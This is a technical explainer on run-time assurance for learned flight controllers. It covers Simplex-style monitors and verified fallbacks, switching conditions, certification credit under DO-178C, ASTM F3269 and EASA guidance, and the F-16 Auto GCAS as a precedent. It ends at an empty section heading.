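# Explaining to certifiers when a verified fallback takes over from a learned controller

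## How a verified fallback overrides a learned controller

Run-time assurance is a way to keep a machine safe while it operates, even though part of its control software is unverified. A complicated controller normally runs the machine. A simpler, verified controller runs alongside it, and a monitor hands over control to the simpler one when the machine comes too close to danger. Much of the work comes from aviation, particularly drones, but engineers have also applied the method to road vehicles, spacecraft and robot arms.

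The complicated controller may be a human pilot, an off-the-shelf autopilot whose maker cannot supply the development records, or a learned controller. A learned controller is produced by training, as a neural network is, and nobody has verified it to the level its task requires. The usual vocabulary comes from a 2021 standard published by ASTM International, a standards organisation. The standard is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* and is better known as F3269.

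### Why a trained network resists ordinary certification

Approval ordinarily rests on evidence produced during design. Engineers work out what would follow if each piece of hardware or software failed, then develop each piece as rigorously as the consequences of its failure require. ASTM calls this design-time assurance. Developers who follow DO-178C, the usual guide for airborne software, produce written requirements, code that traces back to them, test cases, and evidence that the code has no unintended functions. The first edition of F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), lists these same items as the ones developers of complex functions struggle to produce.

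A neural network's behaviour depends on many numerical weights that training adjusted together, so a reviewer cannot match any one weight to a requirement. Reviewers can trace the code that multiplies the weights, but reading it does not tell them whether the aircraft will turn the right way. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) adds some practical problems. Networks give unreliable outputs on inputs unlike their training data, and an attacker can provoke a confident wrong answer by changing an input too slightly for a person to see. The processors that run networks are built for average speed, so output delays vary considerably, which is awkward in a control loop.

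Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, find that formal verification, meaning proof that a program meets a stated specification, has severe scaling problems with the largest models. Writing the specification is also a problem. To prove that a network recognises runways correctly, someone must first define a runway in terms of pixels.

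That leaves testing, which would take impractically long. Commercial aviation requires its most serious class of failure to be "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. Even if the network never failed in testing, a developer would need about three billion flight hours to claim that rate with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take some 340 years to log those hours, and because retraining changes the weights, testing would have to start again for each new version.

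### One control cycle

Run-time assurance limits what the network's commands can do to the vehicle without proving the network itself. The ASTM standard divides the system into five parts. The learned controller is the "complex function", the standard's term for anything without accepted design assurance. The other four are the input manager, the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which is the fallback controller.

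At the start of each cycle, the input manager checks data from both assured and unassured sources before any other trusted component uses it. It discards or flags impossible values. For example, a magnetometer may report a heading as a 32-bit integer, which can hold numbers in the billions, but a real heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees. The input manager also compares independent measurements, using known models of how the vehicle behaves, to catch a reading that is plausible on its own but inconsistent with the others.

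The complex function computes a command and sends it to the switch. The safety monitor compares the vehicle's behaviour, the command, or both with a trigger threshold. This threshold lies inside the predefined bounds, which the vehicle must never cross, to allow for delay and error. Until the threshold is exceeded, the switch passes the complex function's command to the vehicle. Once it is exceeded, the monitor selects a recovery function and the switch passes that function's output instead. The recovery function must have an output ready when it is selected, and the switch must have exactly one source at all times.

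After the fallback takes over, it may bring the vehicle back inside the threshold, and the monitor may then return control to the learned controller. The vehicle may instead remain outside the threshold but keep flying safely within the bounds. If it crosses the bounds, ASTM counts that as a failure of the run-time assurance system, however badly the learned controller behaved beforehand.

Four of the five parts must be trusted, so engineers must develop them to the assurance level the safety assessment sets. They must also keep the untrusted part from corrupting the trusted ones. Nesti and colleagues did this on a single chip by running the neural network under Linux in one isolated compartment and the monitor and fallback in another, with a small supervising program between the two. They tested it on a balancing pendulum and a wheeled rover, and in both the fallback prevented faults that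 the network would have caused.

This approach appeals to developers because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, proving the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and nobody has to repeat the proof when that controller changes. They also warn against relying too heavily on the method, which is meant to add confidence to a controller that already deserves some. ASTM likewise advises designers not to use it as a substitute for a well-designed complex function, and the 2017 edition of its standard treats repeated use of the fallback in one mission as a possible sign that the main controller is not performing properly.

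### Where the idea came from

The design predates the current interest in neural networks. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and others on the "Simplex architecture", for safely upgrading control systems while they run. An engineer could let a promising but untried controller operate the system, with the old one ready to take over.

Lui Sha, who co-wrote that paper, applied the idea to aerospace in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, summarizes the proposal as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. Lecture slides on the 2001 paper, which share its title, illustrate it with the Boeing 777, whose flight control software pairs a sophisticated new primary controller with a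 secondary one based on the older 747.

The scheme got the name "run-time assurance" from a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, that study set out the mathematics of safe and unsafe boundaries and separated the calculations to be done before flight from those to be done during it. A second study for the Air Force, in 2015, considered run-time assurance at every level from the inner control loop to mission planning for a whole fleet, allowed several fallbacks in one system, and built a safety argument that an authority could examine. ASTM published the first standard in 2017 and the current edition in 2021.

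The basic structure has not changed since. Zheng and colleagues put a Simplex layer beneath systems that use large language and vision models, with a verified safe controller at the bottom. Standards for the learned components are less settled. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, lists the joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development.

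### What the monitor watches

Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish two main variants of the architecture. In one, the monitor observes the vehicle as a whole and does not directly examine the learned controller. For example, in a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center, if the aircraft violates a geofence (a boundary drawn on the map), the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. In the other variant, the monitor examines the learned controller's output.

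A small example from Hobbs and colleagues makes the difference plain. A car is heading straight for a wall. Let it accelerate or brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, and let the fallback be full braking. From speed *v* the car needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so at distance *d* from the wall the fallback can still save it as long as

2*d* − *v*² ≥ 0.

The states that satisfy this inequality make up the safety envelope. At 4 metres per second, the envelope ends 8 metres from the wall. A car 5 metres away at that speed has not yet hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash.

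A vehicle-level monitor needs only the speed and the distance, and it works the same way whether a network, a person or a faulty cable is producing the commands. It reacts late, because a bad command has already moved the car by the time those numbers change, so the threshold has to leave room for the delay. A command-level monitor can act earlier. One algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues describe calculates the state the car would be in one time step later if the command went through. If that state is inside the envelope, the algorithm passes the command. Otherwise, it substitutes the fallback's command. This method depends on a model of the vehicle, and a poor model can lead it to block a safe command or pass an unsafe one. ASTM permits both kinds of monitoring and any combination of them.

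Nesti and colleagues note that a monitor could also read the network's internal activations or use statistical tests for unfamiliar inputs, though they used neither in their experiments. These signals might give even earlier warning, but they are much harder to explain. An inspector can picture 9 metres and 4 metres per second, but not an activation value.

### Switching and filtering

In a Simplex design, control switches entirely from one controller to the other. Suppose the car's designer sets the switch to trigger when 2*d* − *v*² falls to 2. At a steady 4 metres per second, the learned controller has full control until the car is 9 metres from the wall. The fallback then brakes fully and, if the system has no delay, the car stops 1 metre from the wall.

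A filter works differently. It keeps the learned controller in charge and adjusts its command by the least amount that safety requires. Write *h* for the margin 2*d* − *v*², *u*<sub>des</sub> for the acceleration that the learned controller commands and *u* for the acceleration that the car receives. At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>)², subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

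The designer chooses α, which must increase with *h* and equal zero when *h* does. The constraint lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large and prevents it from shrinking once it reaches zero. With the simplest choice, α(*h*) = *h*, the filter permits a car travelling at 4 metres per second to accelerate fully when it is 16 metres from the wall. At 12 metres the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 10 it must brake at half strength or harder, and at 8 it must brake fully. Engineers call a suitable *h* a control barrier function. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns the use of these functions on a crewed-size jet, the VISTA F-16.

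Hobbs and colleagues compare switching with filtering. Switching is abrupt, and near the threshold a system may chatter, moving rapidly back and forth between controllers, which wears out actuators and alarms passengers. Designers can reduce this by latching the fallback, so that it stays in control until the system meets a separate release condition. Filtering gives smooth corrections but requires more computation and more complex mathematics. Advocates of Simplex reply that simple switching logic and a preplanned fallback are easier to verify. They are probably also easier to discuss with an outsider, because a switch is a definite event with a time and a cause, whereas a filter may alter commands slightly for minutes on end.

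### Who judges the arrangement

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that authorities approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. The applicant, normally the manufacturer, submits a design. The authority consults the applicant and sets the certification basis, which consists of the applicable regulations and any special conditions. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is a plan for satisfying them. In the United States the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration, and Sovero (2026), in *Aircraft Certification*, lists Parts 21 and 25 of the federal aviation regulations as the main rules for large transport aeroplanes.

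The certifier (the authority or an assessor acting for it) decides whether the evidence is sufficient. An auditor has the narrower job of checking that the analyses, code and test records behind the application exist, agree with one another and describe the system that will fly. Neither is likely to have designed the monitor, and either may come from a different branch of engineering.

Most of what certifiers must examine is familiar. The fallback is conventional control software, the switch only selects an input, and certifiers don't have to trust the network. The less familiar part is the switching condition, the exact rule for when control passes to the fallback and back. Even a perfect fallback is useless if it takes over after the vehicle has left the safety envelope. Switching too readily does harm more gradually, because false alarms undermine users' confidence in the system, as ASTM's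 2017 edition notes. Nesti and colleagues stress that engineers have to design the condition anew for each system, so certifiers can't simply reuse the rule from an earlier application.

The rule is also easy to miswrite. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues define a controller that uses the fallback whenever *h*(*x*) ≥ ε, where *h* is the safety margin and ε is a small positive number. Taken literally, this would have the fallback driving except near the edge of the envelope, where the car needs it. The accompanying sentence describes the intended rule, activation near the boundary, so a careful reader can see that the inequality is reversed, but someone with only the formula might not. The sentence alone would not be enough either, because "near" doesn't specify the value of ε, the quantities that go into *h* or the fallback that the calculation assumes. Can anyone describe a switching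 condition in words that a person can check and that are still true?

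## Agreeing what the certifier will give credit for

The applicant and the certifier have to agree what the run-time assurance arrangement will get credit for before anyone examines a switching condition. Certifiers give "credit" when they accept a piece of evidence towards a requirement. An applicant using run-time assurance wants the certifier to accept less evidence about the learned controller because a verified fallback can take over. The certifier may grant that credit in full, in part or not at all. The more credit the certifier grants, the more depends on the switching condition, because the monitor and the fallback have to make up for whatever the applicant hasn't shown about the learned controller.

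The applicant and the authority also have to agree on what the arrangement protects, which ASTM calls the "larger system". Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain that the applicant defines it with the authority, and that it may be a whole aircraft or only its propulsion. If a monitor keeps an engine within its limits, the applicant gets credit for the engine but must still argue separately that the aircraft is safe.

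### How a failure's worst effect sets the assurance level

For large aeroplanes, section 25.1309 of the US regulations requires applicants to show that failures with worse effects are less likely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes one way to do this in an advisory circular, AC 25.1309, which sorts failures by their effects. ARP4754, an SAE guideline, gives each class of effect an assurance level, and DO-178C lists the objectives that software developers must meet at each level.

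| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: death or serious injury to a few occupants, or a large loss of safety margin | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or increase in crew workload | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
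| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | no fixed figure | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | none | E | 0 |

Authorities use these levels to require rigorous development instead of a failure rate, because software fails from design errors rather than wear. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but a wrong line of code gives the wrong answer every time the same conditions arise. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and people other than the developers must check more of the work.

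*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through this process for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a neural network. The networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing, and the flight management system combines their estimates into steering commands for the autopilot.

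The team asked how each function could fail and what would happen in each phase of flight. Steering might stop altogether or be wrong without anyone noticing. They classed both failures as catastrophic during landing, which gives the function level A. They kept that level even for a version in which a pilot supervises the autopilot and can override it.

### How a monitor can carry the burden

If a separate safety monitor watches a piece of software, DO-178C allows developers to build that software to the level that matches the loss of its function, rather than the level its worst failure would suggest. The lower level is enough because the monitor turns a wrong output into no output. Developers must build the monitor itself to the level of the worst failure, show that it detects the faults in question, and make sure that no single failure can disable both the monitor and the software it watches.

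For the runway system, a monitor alone would earn the applicant no credit. If it disconnected a network that was steering wrongly, it would replace incorrect steering with no steering, and Paul and colleagues class both as catastrophic. The applicant also needs a fallback that can keep the aircraft straight. The system can then keep steering without the network, so the network can be given a lower assurance level.

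ARP4754 limits how far the network's assurance level can be lowered. Where a catastrophic outcome would take errors in two independent functions, developers may build one to level A and the other to a lower level, but no lower than C. A network at level C would still need most of the evidence described in the previous section, which is hard to produce. An applicant who wants to use a network with no accepted assurance is therefore asking for more credit than is customary.

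### Whether the learned controller still needs evidence

ASTM F3269-21 is a standard for that request. Under it, the four trusted components must meet the assurance level that the learned controller would otherwise have needed. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, a safety-critical function calls for level A, so all four components must reach level A.

The arrangement makes updates much cheaper. One stated aim of the 2021 edition is to let developers upgrade the unassured function after initial certification with as little change to the approval as possible.

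ASTM uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Designers must account for every delay from sensor to completed recovery, and must use the system only within its coverage, where both the monitor and the fallback work. The warning against using run-time assurance to excuse a poor main controller is a "should", so a developer could ignore it and still comply.

Brat and Pai (2023) are stricter in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA. They agree that the monitor's assurance must match the worst effect the monitor is there to prevent, and add that it must never be lower than that of the monitored system. But they hold that adding a monitor and a fallback does not relieve the monitored system of any of its own assurance obligations.

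They give two reasons. First, an applicant has to show that the combined system is safe, and evidence about the learned controller adds a defence against dangerous interactions that may emerge when the parts work together. Second, ASTM warns about poor design, and they argue that someone has to decide whether a controller's design is poor, using the assurance objectives as the basis.

ASTM asks for less because conventional evidence for some functions cannot be produced at any reasonable cost. Requiring it would keep those functions off aircraft, including some that might prevent accidents. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a light-aircraft autopilot that continues to learn in flight, an example contributed by Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA. A fallback protects against the autopilot's mistakes, and the pilot can disengage it or take the controls. Vukas and his co-authors argue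 that this kind of layered protection could make private flying safer by admitting equipment that certification costs now exclude.

The runway system can serve to test both positions. Suppose an applicant adds a fallback that steers by the runway's radio beam, as existing automatic landing systems do, and a monitor that switches to it when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. Both reach level A. Let *q* be the probability that the network needs rescuing on a given landing, and *p* the probability that the monitor or the fallback then fails. If the two are independent,

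probability of leaving the runway = *q* × *p*.

If *p* is one in 100,000 and the network needs rescuing once in 10,000 landings, the aircraft leaves the runway once in a billion landings. If a retrained version needs rescuing once in 100 landings, that rate rises a hundredfold to once in ten million, even though no assured component has changed.

These probabilities are invented, but a network's performance can vary widely with conditions. Paul and colleagues report results for a network that other researchers had trained on 179,327 simulated images of one runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. Its squared error was four to six times as high on new night images as on the others. An update that slightly improved the average could easily make night landings worse.

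If *p* were zero, *q* would affect only how often the fallback had to intervene, and ASTM's position would be safe. In practice *p* is never zero, because a mathematical proof that the fallback always succeeds relies on assumptions it cannot prove, such as that the radio beam will be available and that the tyres will grip as the model predicts.

The network might also overload the landing gear by weaving from side to side while staying within the permitted distance of the centreline. The monitor measures only distance from the centreline, so it would never trigger the fallback, and a better fallback would not help. To address this hazard, the applicant would need either a second monitor or evidence about the network itself.

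So the certifier can reasonably exempt the network from level A, but not from all scrutiny. The applicant should at least measure how often the fallback has to take over from the network in each operating condition, repeat the measurement after every update, and list the hazards the monitor does not check for. Nagarajan and colleagues mention a 2016 study of autopilots for light aircraft in which Hook and others similarly concluded that the main controller need not be a complete black box, and that an applicant can claim partial credit for whatever assurance it already has.

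Brat and Pai's full demand is harder to meet, because nobody has settled what evidence would satisfy it. In 2024, NASA published a collection of suitable evidence for learned components, but it concentrated on networks that learned from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. Flight controllers often learn by reinforcement instead, through trial and error with a numerical reward.

Brat and Pai recommend more rigorous reasoning about the monitor and the fallback than ASTM does. They say developers should verify that the fallback is correct and safe from any state in which the monitor could switch to it. Developers should also state each safety property precisely, in formal logic if possible, and be able to trace every requirement to the monitor's code and back. Finally, they recommend a structured argument that the running monitor does what its specification requires. None of ASTM's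 numbered requirements calls for such an argument, or for an explanation of the switching condition that an outsider could follow.

### The argument under military criteria

Military aircraft go through a separate approval process. In the United States, engineers assess them against MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of airworthiness criteria written with conventional controllers in mind. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) tried to satisfy the criteria with a neural controller behind a filter instead of a switch.

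They write the usual reasoning as

*C* ∧ *V* ∴ *P*.

Here *C* stands for what engineers have verified about the controller, *V* for what they have verified about the vehicle, and *P* for the safety properties they want to establish. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∴ means "therefore". With run-time assurance the reasoning becomes

*C*′ ∧ *R* ∧ *V*′ ∴ *P*,

where *R* is what they have verified about the run-time assurance, and the primes mark simpler sets of properties. The controller's share shrinks but stays in the formula. That puts Rowanhill and colleagues closer to the compromise reached in the runway example than to a complete exemption for the network.

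The team then checked the handbook's sections on system safety and software for criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the listed methods. They found two, and for both, complete verification of the network is impractical. Criterion 14.3.3 concerns evaluating software to eliminate hazardous events, and criterion 15.2.3 concerns the plan for integrating and verifying every function.

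They instead offer an argument in steps. Every command from the network passes through the filter, which releases only those that satisfy the safety constraints. If the vehicle is in a safe state now, a command exists that will keep it in a safe state at the next step, so by induction it stays safe. Each claim needs its own evidence. For the constraints, this includes a written specification, peer review and the authority's signature. The vehicle model must be checked against more detailed simulations, and experts must review the derivation of the filter's equations.

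Rowanhill and colleagues found no limitation in using this argument for criterion 15.2.3. The argument works only partly for criterion 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that the constraints rule out. A network that weaves within its limits would remain a problem here too.

They also explain why reviewers need to see the reasoning and not just the supporting files. The evidence for run-time assurance consists of many detailed items, most of which bear on the vehicle's safety only indirectly. Unless the applicant explains how they add up, reviewers have to accept them on trust. The study uses an abstract design to show that such an argument can fit the criteria, but this doesn't mean that an airworthiness authority has accepted one.

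### Binding, proposed and advisory documents

Civil regulations such as section 25.1309 bind every applicant within their scope, and a special condition binds the project for which the authority writes it. AC 25.1309, ARP4754 and DO-178C are advisory. They describe ways of complying that authorities already recognise, but an applicant may propose another. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), which explains parts of the current edition of ARP4754, reminds readers that its contents are recommendations, not regulatory requirements.

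ASTM's standard is voluntary too, and it counts towards an approval only if the authority accepts it as a means of compliance. ASTM envisioned applicants using the 2017 edition this way. In the introduction to the 2021 edition, ASTM acknowledged that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. ASTM still lists that edition as active, but no civil authority appears to have adopted it as a general means of compliance.

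Developers of small drones may need less software assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) is a response to concern that conventional assurance can be excessive for low-risk operations.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards formal rules. The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and applies in phases, amends the basic regulation for aviation. EASA first responded on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, along with acceptable means of compliance and guidance.

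AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation was to last three months and that the proposal prepares for AI-based assistance and for teams of people and AI. The proposal has not been adopted, and even after adoption it would need a second notice. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that, according to EASA, this notice will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules.

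EASA scales its requirements by safety impact and by how much authority the AI has. Its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities describes the levels of authority (EASA, 2026). At level 1, AI assists a person. At level 2, it automatically makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. At level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A learned flight controller with an automatic fallback would probably be level 2 if a pilot supervises it and level 3 if nobody does.

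EASA's concept papers are more detailed, but they are advisory. EASA describes Issue 02, from March 2024, as a usable first set of objectives but not definitive guidance. The agency can still refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how a particular project will settle a disputed or novel point. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, so the advice can become binding on individual applicants.

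Issue 02 has separate chapters for analysing the application, assuring the learning process, human factors and "safety risk mitigation". A monitor with a fallback fits best under mitigation. Because the paper also includes learning assurance, EASA's structure is closer to Brat and Pai's position than to ASTM's. An applicant could use a fallback to reduce the remaining risk, but should still expect questions about the network's training data and performance.

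EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 automation, including operations with a remote or absent human user (EASA, 2026). These additions bring many learned flight controllers under the guidance for the first time. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still labels the paper "proposed".

In its conference paper, EASA asks for explanations that let users, organisations and authorities understand a system's intended function, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the safety and operational context requires. EASA also expects people to have a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what needs independent assessment.

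Much of this concerns human override, but the same questions apply to the switching condition of an automatic fallback. A pilot needs to know when the fallback will take over, and a certifier needs to know which assumptions set the trigger threshold. EASA's general wording doesn't specify whether a short description of the condition is enough or the certifier also needs the exact inequality.

One passage in the conference paper resembles ASTM's reasoning. According to the passage, AI tools that approved organisations use may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Tools whose outputs people rely on without such a check should be qualified in proportion to the risk. The passage concerns supporting tools, not controllers in flight, where a monitor has only a fraction of a second to check a command and usually checks it against a few safety limits.

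**Industry standards.** SAE and EUROCAE planned to publish their joint standard for learned components (ARP6983 in America, ED-324 in Europe) in June 2026, but neither appears to have done so by early December. The latest known timetable already included a second SAE ballot in March 2026, after the first drew about 1,800 comments.

In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft of their standard, SAE International and EUROCAE limited the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Applicants would still have to carry out the usual hazard assessment, and could not use the standard if that assessment gave an assurance level above C.

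The limit at level C happens to match the lowest level that ARP4754 allows for one of two independent functions whose combined failure would be catastrophic. An applicant might therefore build the monitor and fallback to level A and the network to level C under the new standard. The runway networks, which learned from labelled images, could in principle take this route once the standard appears. SAE and EUROCAE have left reinforcement learning for a second issue of the standard, so a controller trained that way could not use the first. EUROCAE does not expect even its study of the gaps until June 2027.

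In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out the agency's plan, which is not a rule, for showing that AI is safe before it enters use in aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, assesses run-time assurance as a way to reduce risk. Its recommendations include new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and further research on real-time monitoring. This suggests that adding a fallback to the existing processes has not solved the problem of certifying AI.

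The runway study is also FAA-sponsored research, and carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Paul and colleagues use it to test a different route to approval, called the Overarching Properties. Under this approach, an applicant argues that the developers specified the right behaviour (intent), that the product follows the specification (correctness) and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The FAA and NASA are considering basing another means of compliance on these properties, for software that existing standards do not suit.

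This route could accommodate a switching condition quite well. Intent would cover whether the chosen threshold protects the aircraft, correctness would cover whether the code implements that threshold, and innocuity would cover whether the fallback might cause harm by taking over unnecessarily. The applicant would have to argue all three in terms the certifier can follow.

### Whether any civil approval rests on such a fallback

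No civil authority appears to have approved an aircraft based on a fallback that overrides a learned flight controller. Certifiers do accept automatic overrides of pilots and of conventional equipment, but in those cases the main controller is a licensed person or an assured system. EASA's roadmap describes its early concept papers as preparing for AI that supports pilots and air traffic controllers, a more modest role than flying the aircraft. The abstract of *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms* (Brown, 2025) calls regulatory approval for machine learning in aircraft a "formidable task".

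The first applicant would have to negotiate credit for its project alone, in Europe probably through a special condition. The applicant could offer ASTM's architecture as the means of compliance, but should expect to add evidence about how often the fallback has to take over from the network and which hazards the monitor cannot detect.

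## Automatic overrides that certifiers and operators already accept

Fighter aircraft, trains and insulin pumps already carry automatic functions that override whoever or whatever is in control. An applicant who wants credit for a fallback behind a learned controller can cite these functions as precedents. But most of them override a person or a conventional program, and they act on a few quantities that an outsider can follow.

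### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot just before impact, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. Brat and Pai cite it as run-time assurance already in service. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, recount how NASA adapted the fighter software for other aircraft, and how the FAA's interest in the result led to ASTM's working group on the standard.

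Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told the student to pull up, and an instructor in another aircraft shouted the same order over the radio three times. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

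Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react. So it often comes when the pilot has the situation under control, and pilots learn to ignore it. An automatic system can wait to act until the pilot could no longer avoid the crash.

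The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. A higher requirement overrides a lower one, so the system goes inactive if a recovery might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the job. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains why preventing collisions comes last. If the system cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, a recovery could pull it into the ground, and if the system keeps interrupting normal flying, pilots will switch it off. The designers therefore accepted some missed interventions to avoid harmful and needless ones.

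Griffin and colleagues also describe the calculation. Many times during a flight, the computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately, rolling level and then pulling up at 5 g. It scans a digital map of the ground ahead, divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path, and keeps the highest point in each to form a side view of the terrain. If the predicted path touches this terrain profile, the computer requests a recovery.

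The software that flies the recovery must meet flight-safety certification standards and run on redundant computers. Designers may put other parts, such as the terrain calculation, on equipment without redundancy, as long as the flight control system monitors its health. This division may not satisfy ASTM's later standard, which sets the assurance level for both the safety monitor and the fallback.

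#### The trigger as time left

Engineers describe how close the aircraft is to disaster by its "available reaction time", which is how long it can delay the recovery and still clear the ground. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, prefers time to distance because time accounts for speed, dive angle and the aircraft's performance. In a second and a half, an aircraft descending at 200 metres per second loses 300 metres of height, while one descending at 20 metres per second loses only 30. A single height limit that was safe for the faster descent would be needlessly high for the slower one.

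Flight tests showed how long Auto GCAS had to wait before acting. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report that pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Auto GCAS has to act within the "nuisance budget", the interval between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move together as that last moment approaches.

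Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, restate a mathematical version of the same idea. Write *h*<sub>a</sub>(*t*) for the aircraft's altitude during the recovery, *h*<sub>g</sub>(*t*) for the height of the terrain and *h*<sub>b</sub> for a fixed safety buffer. An intervention is free of nuisance if

min |*h*<sub>a</sub>(*t*) − *h*<sub>g</sub>(*t*)| = *h*<sub>b</sub>

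and at least one control input stays at its permitted limit until the closest approach. In other words, the aircraft recovers as late and as hard as it safely can. Their own controller, which uses barrier functions, avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated F-16 dives.

The phrase "no time left to avoid the ground" summarises this rule well, but it omits the aircraft model and terrain map that the computer needs to calculate the time left. If the map shows a ridge 50 metres too low, the system acts too late, even though the phrase still describes the rule correctly.

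#### Approval, evidence and results

The US Air Force approved the system for its aircraft after long testing. Skoog counts over 2,500 automatic recoveries and more than 40 evaluation pilots in 22 years of work on a research F-16. The final test programme began each series with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, then reduced it to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. The 1.5 seconds was the minimum for testing, not the trigger threshold in service. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000 recoveries in that programme and describes later adjustments to the predictions and altitude buffers that increased protection and reduced nuisance.

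Pilots also had to accept the system, since they can turn it off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to build their trust. The pilots also liked that the recovery resembled the one they had learned in training. But pilots may come to trust the system too much and fly more aggressively, using the chevrons to judge how low they can go.

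According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, Auto GCAS has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 and moved to the F-35 in 2019. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on 2 December 2026 that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a similar system, which takes over its F-16s when a crash is imminent.

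The saves are strong evidence that the fallback works when pilots need it, but they don't show how often it activates unnecessarily. A civil applicant has a harder case to make on that point. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a descendant of Auto GCAS tuned for light aircraft, which protected the aircraft in 98.5 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. On recordings of over 8,000 real flights, however, the system activated unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of them, especially near airports, where aircraft fly close to the ground on purpose.

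#### A proposal for civil approval

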